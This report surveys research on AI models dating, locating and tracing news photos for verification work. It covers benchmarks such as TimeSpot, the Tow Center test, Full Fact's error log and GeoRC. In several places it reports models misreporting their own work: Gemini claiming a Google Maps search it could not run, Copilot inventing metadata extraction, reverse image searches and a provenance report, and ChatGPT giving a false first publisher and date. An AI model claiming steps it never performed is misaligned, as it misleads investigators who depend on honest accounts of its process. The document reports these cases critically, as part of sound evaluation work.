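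All of this requires knowing the location first. If the post stood at latitude 45°, the same shadow would put the photo 32 minutes further from solar noon, and each degree of longitude shifts solar noon by four minutes. These are modest errors in time for such large errors in location. The 37 km median error that Anthropic reported for its best model on Flickr photos would change the time by only about two minutes. But telling morning from afternoon requires a compass direction, which a photo rarely contains. Investigators usually get it by matching a wall or street in the photo to a satellite image, which requires knowing almost the exact spot. A model that finds only the approximate location might therefore be unable to tell whether a photo was taken at 10 a.m. or 2 p.m.

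### Guessing the hour and the month

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could tell when and where a photo was taken from the image alone. It used 1,455 ground-level photos from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and scenes full of text. The models were asked for the season, month, local time and daylight phase (sunrise, morning, midday, afternoon, sunset or night), as well as the location. Undergraduates did the same task, as did a group of geology and geography graduates whom the researchers count as experts.

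| | Best model | Experts | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 65.8% (o4-mini) | 86.6% | 68.9% |
| Month | 48.2% (o4-mini) | 46.1% | 28.4% |
| Daylight phase | 64.1% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 92.2% | 77.9% |
| Local time within an hour | 33.7% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| Average error in local time | 3 h 36 min (Mistral Medium 3.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B) | 1 h 36 min | 2 h 41 min |

The column for models favors them, since each row shows the best score from 27 models and no single model achieved all of those scores. The undergraduates still did better on everything except the month. In the Minab footage, shadows distinguished two waves of strikes roughly three hours apart. An average error of more than three and a half hours is too large for distinguishing them.

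Many of the models may not have used the light in the photos at all. Of the 1,455 photos, 584 were taken in the afternoon, so a program that always answered "afternoon" would have scored 40% on daylight phase. Fifteen of the 27 models scored less. Visible shadows also didn't help much with estimating the exact time. GPT-5-mini placed fewer than a quarter of photos within an hour of the true time whatever the main clue was, including sun and shadows, although it is one of the weaker models on this measure.

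For photos taken at night, models tended to guess a popular evening time such as 20:30. They confused sunrise with sunset, which have similar colours, and this caused an error of about 11 hours on one photo from Uruguay. In streets where buildings blocked the low sun, they guessed too late. They did much better when the light was simple. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the time of a desert sunset photo to within about nine minutes.

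Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct country for 77% of the same photos, compared with 68% for the experts. Models that recognise places better than the experts are still well behind them at working out when a photo was taken. Wasi and colleagues say that models trail the experts on every question about time, but their figures show o4-mini slightly ahead of them at identifying the month.

These results are dated because the newest model tested is GPT-5.2, and the comparison leaves out all the models that led Bellingcat's 2026 geolocation test. Newer models may well do better. The human figures are a low standard for professional work, because the experts had no calculator and got the hour wrong in four out of ten photos. In two worked examples where the place and date were known, Bellingcat estimated the time to within about 15 minutes.

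The times used to score answers may also be wrong. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) warns that timestamps on social media photos are often missing, wrong or not adjusted to the local time zone. Wasi and colleagues took their reference times from metadata and had people reject photos whose light didn't fit the recorded time. That check would catch a midnight timestamp on a photo of a sunny street, but it would probably miss a camera clock that was an hour off, which is enough for a right answer to be marked wrong.

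Software built specifically to estimate when a photo was taken is not dramatically better. In *GT-Loc*, Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025) describe a program of the same name that is not a language model. It learned from photos with known times and places to match an image to the most similar combination of month and hour. On images from webcams that weren't in its training data, its average error was 2.72 hours and 1.40 months, though these errors can't be compared directly with TimeSpot's because the images differ. Shatwell and colleagues also explain that finding the sun's position in the picture isn't enough, because a program would still need the date, the location and the direction the camera was facing.

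### Guessing the year

Shadows can't reveal the year, because the sun follows nearly the same path every year. To find the year, investigators depend on clothing, cars, phones and recognisable events. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *GTPred*, give the example of a rally with joke signs that mention one of the Beatles. The signs date the photo to 1966, which helps identify the place as Union Square in San Francisco. GPT-5.1 missed the clue and got the location wrong.

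GTPred contains 370 photos spanning more than 120 years, from a website that explains the answers in TimeGuessr, a game about guessing where and when a photo was taken. Li and colleagues asked 15 models without internet access for the year and location of each photo. A guess at a single year scored 1 if exact and lost points in proportion to the error, while locations were scored by country, state, city and place. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 0.876 on the year and 0.853 on the location. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.588 on the year.

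These scores can't be compared with human performance, because the fifteen graduate students who took part rated the models' written reasoning and did not date the photos themselves. Li and colleagues argue that the models hadn't seen the test, partly because those trained after the explanations went online did no better than older ones. This is weak evidence for the open models, since they come from different and generally weaker families. The comparison among OpenAI's models is stronger evidence, since GPT-5.1 scored 0.734 on the year, while the older o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each scored 0.738. Still, the photos themselves may have been online, with dates, long before anyone used them in a game.

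Location mattered much less for estimating the year than it does for estimating the hour. When Li and colleagues removed the geographical information, four of six models got a higher combined score for the year and the reasoning behind it.

*Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for the exact year of 1,028 colour photos from Wikimedia Commons, dated between 1952 and 2025, after excluding any with a visible year. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 56% of the time, with an average error of 1.9 years, and GPT-5.2 was right 41% of the time, with an average error of 3.6 years. Always answering 2012 would have been off by almost ten years on average, so the models clearly use information in the picture. This accuracy could help flag ten-year-old war footage that someone has posted as new, but not a clip from last month.

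A simple search step barely changed the results. Each of three open models described the photo, a program searched sites such as Wikipedia for matching text, and the model answered again using the results. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 35.8% to 37.0%, and MiniCPM-V-4.5's fell from 31.5% to 29.6%. The program followed fixed steps, so this did not test an agent that can choose what to look up next. Stated confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave a confidence of 95 to 99 out of 100, it got the exact year right 58% of the time, compared with 17% when it gave 70 to 79.

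### Grey photos look old

Zhou and colleagues also found that models use a shortcut that could mislead an investigation. They asked models which photo was older in each of 1,200 pairs, then repeated the question with one photo in each pair converted to greyscale.

| Model | Both in colour | Older photo grey | Newer photo grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
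| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |

When the newer photo was black and white, GPT-5.2 scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. InternVL3.5-8B scored far below 50%, so it was mostly picking the black-and-white photo as the older one. The other six models (MiniCPM-V-4.5, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three smaller versions of Qwen3-VL) showed the same bias. In one pair, GPT-5.2 labelled a black-and-white picture of guards at the late Queen's resting place as older than a colour press photo.

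Models showed less bias when asked to consider whether they would give the same answer if the colours were swapped. Across five open models, the average gap between the two grey conditions fell from 48.5 to 27.5 percentage points. With this prompt, the gap was still 38 points for sports photos but only 8 for consumer electronics, where details such as a phone's design indicate the date. Zhou and colleagues didn't test monochrome drone footage of strikes, which has few such clues, but their results are a good reason to distrust a model's estimate that grey footage is old.

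Goswami and Deep (2026), in *Chronological Blindness*, report an even larger gap between people and models, but their result has little bearing on this work. Their benchmark, CHRONOSIGHT, has 1,000 questions about processes such as rusting, ripening and construction. For example, a model must put four stages in order or estimate how much time separates two images. People averaged 0.89, while the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 0.40. The other models tested were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, two sizes of InternVL2, SmolVLM-500M, LLaVA-1.5-13B, MiniCPM-V-4.6 and CogVLM2-19B.

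All eight models are open and have at most 19 billion parameters. Four of them had identical scores on three of the five tasks, possibly because each was repeating a default answer. The images are simple computer-generated drawings, with a coloured ellipse for a fruit and a grey block for a building. Investigators date photos by how far a building has progressed, but CHRONOSIGHT doesn't show whether a model can do this with a real building site. It also can't show whether a model is using the colour shortcut, because colour is the intended clue in several of its processes.

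### Checking a time that somebody has claimed

Investigators usually start with a clip that somebody has posted with a caption, and they need to know whether the caption could be true. This is easier than working out the time from scratch, because they can calculate the shadow that the claimed place, date and time would produce and compare it with the one in the clip.

If a caption said the photo was taken at solar noon, the 2 m post's shadow should be 2.38 m long. The measured 3 m is about a quarter longer, which is too large a difference to come from careless measurement. Something in the caption would be wrong, but the shadow alone isn't enough to tell whether it is the time, the date or the place.

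A match is weaker evidence because the 3 m shadow fits a photo from either equinox in any year. At the June solstice, it would also fit a time about 4 hours 20 minutes from solar noon. Footage from the same week of an earlier year would pass the test. The method doesn't work on night footage, and Full Fact had to use the Kyiv clip's origin to show that it wasn't from Bahrain.

Researchers have built software for such checks, including two systems that are not language models. Shatwell and colleagues describe a 2017 program that compares the sun's position implied by a photo's shadows with the position calculated from the claimed latitude, date and time of day. It assumes that at most one of those three is false. A 2022 system uses the photo, its location and a satellite image to classify the claimed time as consistent or not.

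TimeSpot, GTPred and *Seeing Time* don't give the models a caption to accept or reject. A model whose estimates are typically hours off could hardly refute a caption that is wrong by 40 minutes. It might still detect that the sun is too high in a photo supposedly taken at dawn, or it might just accept the caption. Results for unaided dating of real news photos are discouraging. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* found that only 14 of 280 answers had the place, date and photographer all correct.

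### No test of an agent with a sun calculator

There appears to be no published test of an agent that measures a shadow and runs a sun-position calculator. This omission is strange, because language models can use code to do the calculation. In a loosely similar test, *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2026) reports 95.3% accuracy for an agent that writes code to convert dates between calendars. But that task involves only text, and the question includes every number the agent needs.

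To date a photo from a shadow, the agent has to take its own measurements. It must find the foot of the post and the tip of its shadow, notice if the ground slopes, correct for the camera's angle and work out which way is north. Even with perfect arithmetic, a 10% error in the shadow would put the time off by 24 minutes. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* (2025) concludes that human analysts have no method for getting an exact time either, so a fair test would compare the agent's error in minutes with their usual error on the same photos.

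Such a test would take fairly little work to build. It needs unpublished photos from cameras with accurate clocks. Some photos should come with the location and some without, and the captions should be a mix of true and false. The test should also record the pixels the agent measured and the values it entered. A reviewer could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the agent ran it, since a model can write that it used a shadow tool when it did not.

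## Tests of tracing an image to its source

An older copy of a picture can disprove a caption even when nobody knows where the picture was taken. Chatbots in 2025 were poor at finding such copies, largely because most of them searched by text instead of by image. Newer agents can run a reverse image search, but the main tests require them to judge a claim or give a fact about an event, not to find the earliest copy online.

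### Matching a picture and describing it

A search engine can match a picture without identifying anything in it. Columbia Journalism Review explains that Google's image search and TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and search their databases for similar ones. The investigator then looks through the matches for the oldest copy and for one that credits a photographer or agency.

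If an image is traced to a personal account, the investigator contacts the account's owner. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a viral picture that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP's fact-checkers reached the man who had posted it, a web developer in the Philippines. He said he had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

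Most chatbots in 2025 instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went. But one description can fit many photos. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, running in Deep Research mode, mistook a photo of a house in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake for one of a kitchen in Kharkiv after Russian shelling. Both photos show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. In a war crimes investigation, that mistake would present earthquake damage as evidence of an attack on civilians.

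### The Tow Center's ten photos

The kitchen mix-up comes from a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave ten news photos to Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking. They asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. This was a test of agents because the chatbots could search the web, but the companies weren't advertising them as fact-checkers.

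Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) had the correct place, date and photographer. Photojournalists from major agencies had taken the photos, reputable outlets had published them, and a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

GPT-5 was right just over a quarter of the time. If the researchers divided the queries evenly, it gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six chatbots together gave about three. It sometimes returned addresses of pages that contained the photo, which suggests that it ran a real reverse image search. The overall 5% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent that can match pictures reliably would do.

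The chatbots were best at identifying the location, worse at the date and worst at the photographer. This would be expected if they were working from visible clues, since a photo often shows something about the place but hardly ever the photographer's name. Getting the location wrong also often led a chatbot to get the date and photographer wrong.

One photo, which Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press, showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search used a Spanish-style number plate, southern European architecture and muddy brown water to identify the flood. It then searched for photographers who had covered the flood and identified Saiz. This was the only one of the ten photos that it got completely right. Grok's Deep Research mode found many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It considered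 Venice in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues looked European.

Perplexity's answer was correct, but its method would be hard to defend in an investigation. Several photographers may cover the same flood, so a list of them doesn't establish who took a particular picture. To establish that, the investigator needs a credited copy of the photo, which an ordinary image search finds.

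Every chatbot also labelled at least one of these authentic photos as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, saying that a thorough reverse search hadn't found it in any reputable outlet. Even if GPT-5 did run that search, failing to find a photo is weak evidence that it is fake. Copilot invented an entire provenance report for another photo. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the other way round.

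Chatbots gave more answers in longer research modes, but not necessarily more correct ones. They were more likely to decline or express doubt when Deep Research was off.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with 2026 models, so its figures describe systems that are now more than a year old. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports one weakness that was still present in January. Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told *Wired* that the capture hadn't happened. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, a weakness that also affects image tracing because a chatbot can't trace a new image without searching.

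### Full Fact's record of errors

Full Fact has tested newer models on claims circulating at the time. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they are checking, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

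It didn't report how many questions it had asked, so the list gives no error rate. Counting the entries would also understate the number of wrong answers, because one entry can cover several models. One entry names four systems, all of which mistook a September 2025 march for one in May 2026.

The list is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong. Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 involve pictures or video. In 14 of those, at least one model accepted a fake or edited image as real, such as a picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. In another 11, models misidentified real footage, usually by giving the wrong place or event. In the other two, ChatGPT mistook a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage from Israel.

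Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok described it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT's answer was especially misleading because it gave a false first publisher, date and address, which are the details an investigator hopes to get from tracing a clip.

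Models often corrected their answers after Full Fact published a fact-check, in several cases citing it. These corrections are useful to the public, but they only show that a model can find a fact-check. Even after publication, Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to say that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. The objection about links is serious because a model that can't open a post has no image to match and must rely on whatever text it can find. The results still apply to people who paste a link into a chatbot, but they may understate how well the same models trace an uploaded image.

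Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find Full Fact's articles. X didn't respond to questions about Grok.

A tool that matches pictures can still repeat a false caption. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes four cases in which the AI summary above Google's image search results repeated a false claim from social media. Google blamed the search results, which included posts that paired a matching picture with false information. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon* reports that, after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, a summary misidentified a fake image as a still from a BBC report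 and linked to a real BBC article about the attack. An agent has to check that the picture appears on the page it cites, and then whether that page was the first to publish it.

### Pictures with no camera behind them

Some images have no original photo to find because AI generated them. When people searching for Co asked Google's AI Mode about the picture of him in Portugal, it said the image was authentic, although a Google tool had generated it. NDTV also describes a picture of men marching with torches during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP determined that Gemini had generated it, but Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a genuine photo of the protest.

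AFP reported these cases because the chatbots had failed, so the cases don't show how often chatbots fail. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) measured the failure rate for video in *AI Fools Itself*, a study for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They tested three leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, on clips from OpenAI's Sora video generator with the watermarks removed. The chatbots failed to recognise the clips as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts.

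Chatbots also rejected real photos in the Tow Center's test, so their answers about whether a picture was real were weak evidence either way. AFP's fact-checkers had much stronger evidence in Co's case because they found the person who had made the picture.

### Agents built to check images

Researchers have since built agents with tools for this work. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that receives a picture with no caption and decides whether evidence supports or refutes the scene it shows. At each step, the agent chooses one tool based on the picture and everything it has found so far. It can zoom in, read text, search the web, run a reverse image search, open a source page, or compare the picture with another image. It can take up to 24 actions, and the researchers blocked fact-checking sites so that it couldn't copy a published verdict.

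The test used 1,527 images from EviLens, a collection of 10,174. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's success rates on supported and refuted images, so always giving the same verdict earns only 50%. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy only slightly, from 75.9% to 78.1%, but they raised the share of cases in which it gave both a correct verdict and enough evidence for it from 3.7% to 50.5%.

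Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on successful investigations, had the highest score for evidence, 52.3%. Its balanced accuracy was 79.1%, but about a third of its correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers and had helped to train Qwen3.5-9B, so Qwen's lead of less than two points over GPT-5.5 may not mean much.

EviLens also has a rule that makes it a poor test of tracing. If an AI-generated picture shows something that really happened, the correct verdict is "supported". To an investigator, an AI-generated picture of a real strike is still fabricated evidence.

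*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called AgentFact on social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. AgentFact splits the work among five components, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One plans the investigation, one searches for text and judges each source's reliability, and one runs a reverse image search and looks for signs of tampering or a false caption. The last two weigh the evidence and write an explanation that cites it. If confidence is low, the agent searches again. Xu and colleagues blocked major fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the original fact-check.

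AgentFact correctly labelled 57.8% of 1,268 posts as true, false or unproven, compared with 46.5% for the better of the two other systems tested. It used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model, so an agent using a current one would probably do better.

An AI agent can reach the correct verdict on an image without tracing it to its source, as AgentFact did in one case. A post claimed that a photo showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. Snopes traced the photo to the agency Getty Images, whose original caption said it showed convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. AgentFact also called the claim false and got full credit for the verdict, but it didn't find out what the photo showed. Its evidence was a Getty search page for stock photos of death row inmates and a general page about China's anti-corruption campaign.

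The AVerImaTeC shared task, a competition in checking claims that combine text and images, partly guards against this by counting a correct verdict only if the system's evidence scores above a set threshold (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). Entrants could search the web or use a collection of documents that the organisers supplied. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, which means its system gave a correct verdict with good enough evidence on just over half of the claims.

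The third-placed entry scored 0.35 with a much simpler method. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a fixed sequence that searches the supplied documents, runs each image through Google Lens, and calls GPT-5.1 once. The system isn't an agent, because the model doesn't choose which tools to use, but it beat the organisers' baseline agent, which scored 0.11. The GPT-5.1 call cost an average of 1.3 cents per claim, so it would be cheap to run on thousands of images before people look at them.

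GPT-5.1 received the text of each page that Google Lens found and a note that a similar image had appeared there, but not the image itself, so it couldn't detect a false match. Ullrich and Drchal also discarded pages published after the claim, so the system couldn't use later fact-checks but still had the older pages that could show a photo was recycled.

### How much image search helps

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could identify an event from small visual clues. Its 311 questions use frames from online videos and figures from research papers. A question might ask for the date of an esports broadcast, for example. Agents had up to 20 rounds to search for text or images and zoom in on marked parts of the picture. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 37.6%, compared with 15.1% without search. People with a browser and 10 to 20 minutes per question scored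 22.8%.

Three of these projects measured what happens when an agent loses one kind of search:

| System and measure | Both kinds of search | No image search | No text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviScene: correct verdict with enough evidence | 52.3% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| EviScene: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| AgentFact: correct verdict | 57.0% | 53.4% | 37.3% |
| o3 on MMSearch-Plus: correct answer | 36.0% | 37.0% | 19.3% |

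The EviScene rows show results for the trained Qwen model, the AgentFact rows for an earlier version of the agent, and the o3 rows for o3 without the zoom tool. When EviScene could search but couldn't open source pages or compare pictures, it gave a correct verdict with enough evidence in 46.0% of cases. Reading the sources therefore added about six points, and image search added about 12. Ullrich and Drchal didn't test their system without image search, but they note that about 54% of the evidence in AVerImaTeC should involve reverse image search, which suggests that people checking these claims rely on it heavily.

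Every system did worse without text search than without image search, and o3 did slightly better without image search than with it. But AgentFact received a written claim that it could search for, and none of the scores in the table depends on finding the first copy of the picture. Tao and colleagues also deliberately chose images that Google's image search couldn't find directly. These results therefore don't show that image matching matters little for tracing.

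Agents also skipped image search when it would have helped. Tao and colleagues found 23 easier questions that o3 answered correctly when it received image search results automatically but got wrong when it could choose its own tools. In nine of the ten they examined, o3 had never searched for the image. Across the whole test, it zoomed in on part of a picture 627 times but followed up with an image search only 18 times. When a picture contained a sign or logo, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually read the words and searched for those. These are 2025 models, but the same habit misled the chatbots the Tow Center tested. An investigator could address this by having the software always run a reverse image search first.

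Ullrich and Drchal report that Google Lens often found nothing for older claims or graphic pictures. Many of the results it did find were on Facebook and Instagram, which block automated reading, so the system discarded them. War crimes investigators routinely work with graphic footage from social media, so an agent that relies on Google Lens may do considerably worse for them than its benchmark score suggests.

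### Better evidence or better reasoning

A Stanford-led study found that giving models better evidence improved their fact-checking of written claims far more than reasoning did. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured performance by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

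Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without help. Versions with extra reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when models were given six summaries per claim, the one for that claim was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by recognising the right summary and copying the rating. Web search also helped some models more than the "only moderate gains" the study describes. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and 46% of that model's answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the same claim. Google's models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page.

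All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and chatbots have improved at this kind of task. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. That test didn't involve images either.

*RW-Post* has the closest comparison for images, with evidence taken from Snopes articles. GPT-4o-mini chose the right verdict for 30.6% of posts when given only their text. AgentFact, which uses the same model but searches for its own evidence, got 57.8%. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence that people had found, it got 84.5%. The agent therefore mostly lacked the right evidence, much as in the Stanford study. However, the evidence people had found may have contained hints of the verdict, because GPT-4o had extracted it from the finished fact-checks.

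Accuracy slipped to 83.8% when the picture was added to the text and evidence. GPT-4o-mini was mostly judging what people had written about the picture, after someone at Snopes had already identified the relevant sources. The Stanford result therefore extends to images only in part. It suggests that a model can draw the right conclusion once someone has traced the picture, but it isn't evidence that the model could trace the picture itself.

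An agent that could search past fact-checks by image could still catch a lot of recycled footage. Such a search would have identified the Kyiv building in the supposed Bahrain video once a fact-checker had traced the clip, but it would have found nothing about the Minab video on the day Mehr posted it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that models could do worse on breaking news, where information is incomplete and changes quickly.

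## Whether the written reasons support the answer

A correct location is only a lead until someone else can check each step of the reasoning against evidence they can see in the picture or retrieve themselves.

Sometimes a step fails because the reason is false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a scene from India in Egypt and identified a distant building as a particular sugar factory in Nag Hammadi. Sometimes the reason is true but would fit many places, as when Llama 3.2 supported an Australian location by noting a blue sky with white clouds. Sometimes the model reports a step it never performed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village in a Ukrainian scene, but it had no access to Google Maps.

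The Australian and Ukrainian answers named the right country, so checking only the country would have missed both faults. A reader could discover that the factory was misidentified by comparing the building with photos of the real plant. Rejecting the sky as evidence requires some knowledge of other places, and showing that the search was invented requires a record of what the model did.

### Comparing models' reasons with experts' reasons

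These examples come from *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' explanations with those of three top GeoGuessr players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. The players, who are co-authors, wrote 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves.

The instructions given to the players would also suit an AI agent's report. Players had to describe a feature so that a non-expert could find it, for example as a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap rather than just an Austrian bollard. They also had to say when a clue narrowed the location only slightly.

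To score a model, a small language model acts as judge and rates from 0 to 100 how closely each of the model's points matches any of the expert's. The average is the precision. The judge then rates how well the model's explanation covers each of the expert's points, which gives the recall. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

for each explanation. Naming the same country earns nothing unless both explanations cite the same type of evidence.

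| | Right country | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90.0–97.3% | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 |
| Invented without the photo | n/a | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The experts score only 56.7 against each other because good players choose different clues for the same scene, so 56.7 is a more realistic target than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country more often than one of the experts and was six points behind Casapu, but its explanations scored 13 points below the experts' average. The bottom row is for explanations that a language model made up from the city and country, without the photo. Llama 3.2, which was given the photos, scored only six points higher.

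Gemini 3 Pro's precision is three points below the experts' and its recall is 27 points below, so its main weakness is leaving out clues that the experts used. Many of those clues are small, such as snow poles far down a Norwegian road. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when software shrinks the image. When the researchers shrank one image, Gemma 3 changed its answer from North Dakota to Kharkiv, but cited overhead power lines both times.

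The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. Some of the experts' clues also came from the Street View camera or car, which wouldn't help with a phone video.

A bigger limitation is that the judge never sees the photo. It can give points for an invented detail that resembles an expert's clue, and it gives none for a genuine clue that the expert left out. However, a judge that could see the image agreed less well with human graders (a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.69). Even the judge without the image was off by about 12 points on a typical explanation. Averaging over 800 explanations makes the overall gap fairly reliable, but the score for any one explanation is close to useless for deciding whether to trust that explanation.

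James Hays, one of the researchers, notes in an article from Georgia Tech that the invented details often fit the correct answer. He believes models recognise the place first and then look for evidence to support it. The explanations do tend to start with the conclusion, but the prompt asked for the location before the evidence, so the order alone is weak evidence for his view.

For verification, it hardly matters whether the answer came before the reasons. A human investigator may also recognise a street at a glance and look for proof afterwards. If the proof is visible and rules out other streets, a reader can accept the identification without knowing what prompted it.

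One proposed remedy is to make models tie each reason to evidence. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yang, Deng and colleagues turned expert players' explanations into a library of short rules. Their system must support each major claim with something visible in the image and a rule from the library. They report promising results on GeoRC, though a system built from expert explanations might score well partly by imitating how experts write.

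### Whether models used the clues that mattered

A benchmark called EarthWhere gives more credit for the clues that do most to identify a place. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, took 310 images and 861 clues that volunteers had checked from videos in which people work out a location step by step. A clue had to be a visible feature, such as a road marking, not a conclusion drawn from it.

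The clue score depends on which clues appear in the model's reasoning. Each clue has a Shapley weight, the average improvement in the answer from adding that clue to every possible combination of the others. Suppose a shop sign alone would allow an answer worth 0.8, a type of tree alone 0.2, and both together 0.9. The sign adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.75. By the same method, the tree's weight is 0.15. A model that mentions only the tree therefore scores 0.15, although it used half of the clues.

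Using the right clues was only weakly correlated with getting the right answer. The correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 across the models and averaged about 0.25, which would account for roughly 6% of the variation in answers. Qian and colleagues found that models often used several clues correctly but missed the decisive one. Because the correlation is weak, plausible reasoning about visible clues is poor evidence that the location is right.

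Some of the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5 had a low clue score, but it shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so it may have used clues that the summary left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy in the benchmark and some of the highest clue scores, but it had also extracted the candidate clues from the videos and estimated their weights.

Six models answered the street-level questions both with and without web search. The table shows their averages for questions that called for a place name.

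| Source of images | Answer score, no search | Answer score, search | Clue score, no search | Clue score, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (mostly Europe and America) | 72.2% | 76.9% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Bilibili (mostly China) | 21.4% | 22.8% | 0.42 | 0.38 |

With search, the models' answers got slightly better, but their reasoning mentioned fewer of the important clues. They may have found the answer on a web page and so written less about the picture. That would be acceptable if they cited the page and showed that it depicted the same place, but the clue score covers only what is visible in the image.

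On a separate set of 500 images where the models only had to choose the country, search lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o's by 13.2. These images contained few details worth searching for. In one case, GPT-4o noticed the trees and fencing and got the location right without search, but overlooked them and got it wrong when it searched. Mao and colleagues found that search also had mixed effects on newer agents, helping 7 of 13 models on the GeoGuessr championship rounds and only 4 of 13 on their other set of locations.

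### Steps that never happened

The Tow Center's 2025 test of chatbots on news photos produced an extreme case of invented work. Researchers gave Microsoft's Copilot a screenshot of a photo from the earthquake in Myanmar. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Copilot claimed to have:

- extracted the camera's metadata, although the screenshot contained none
- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
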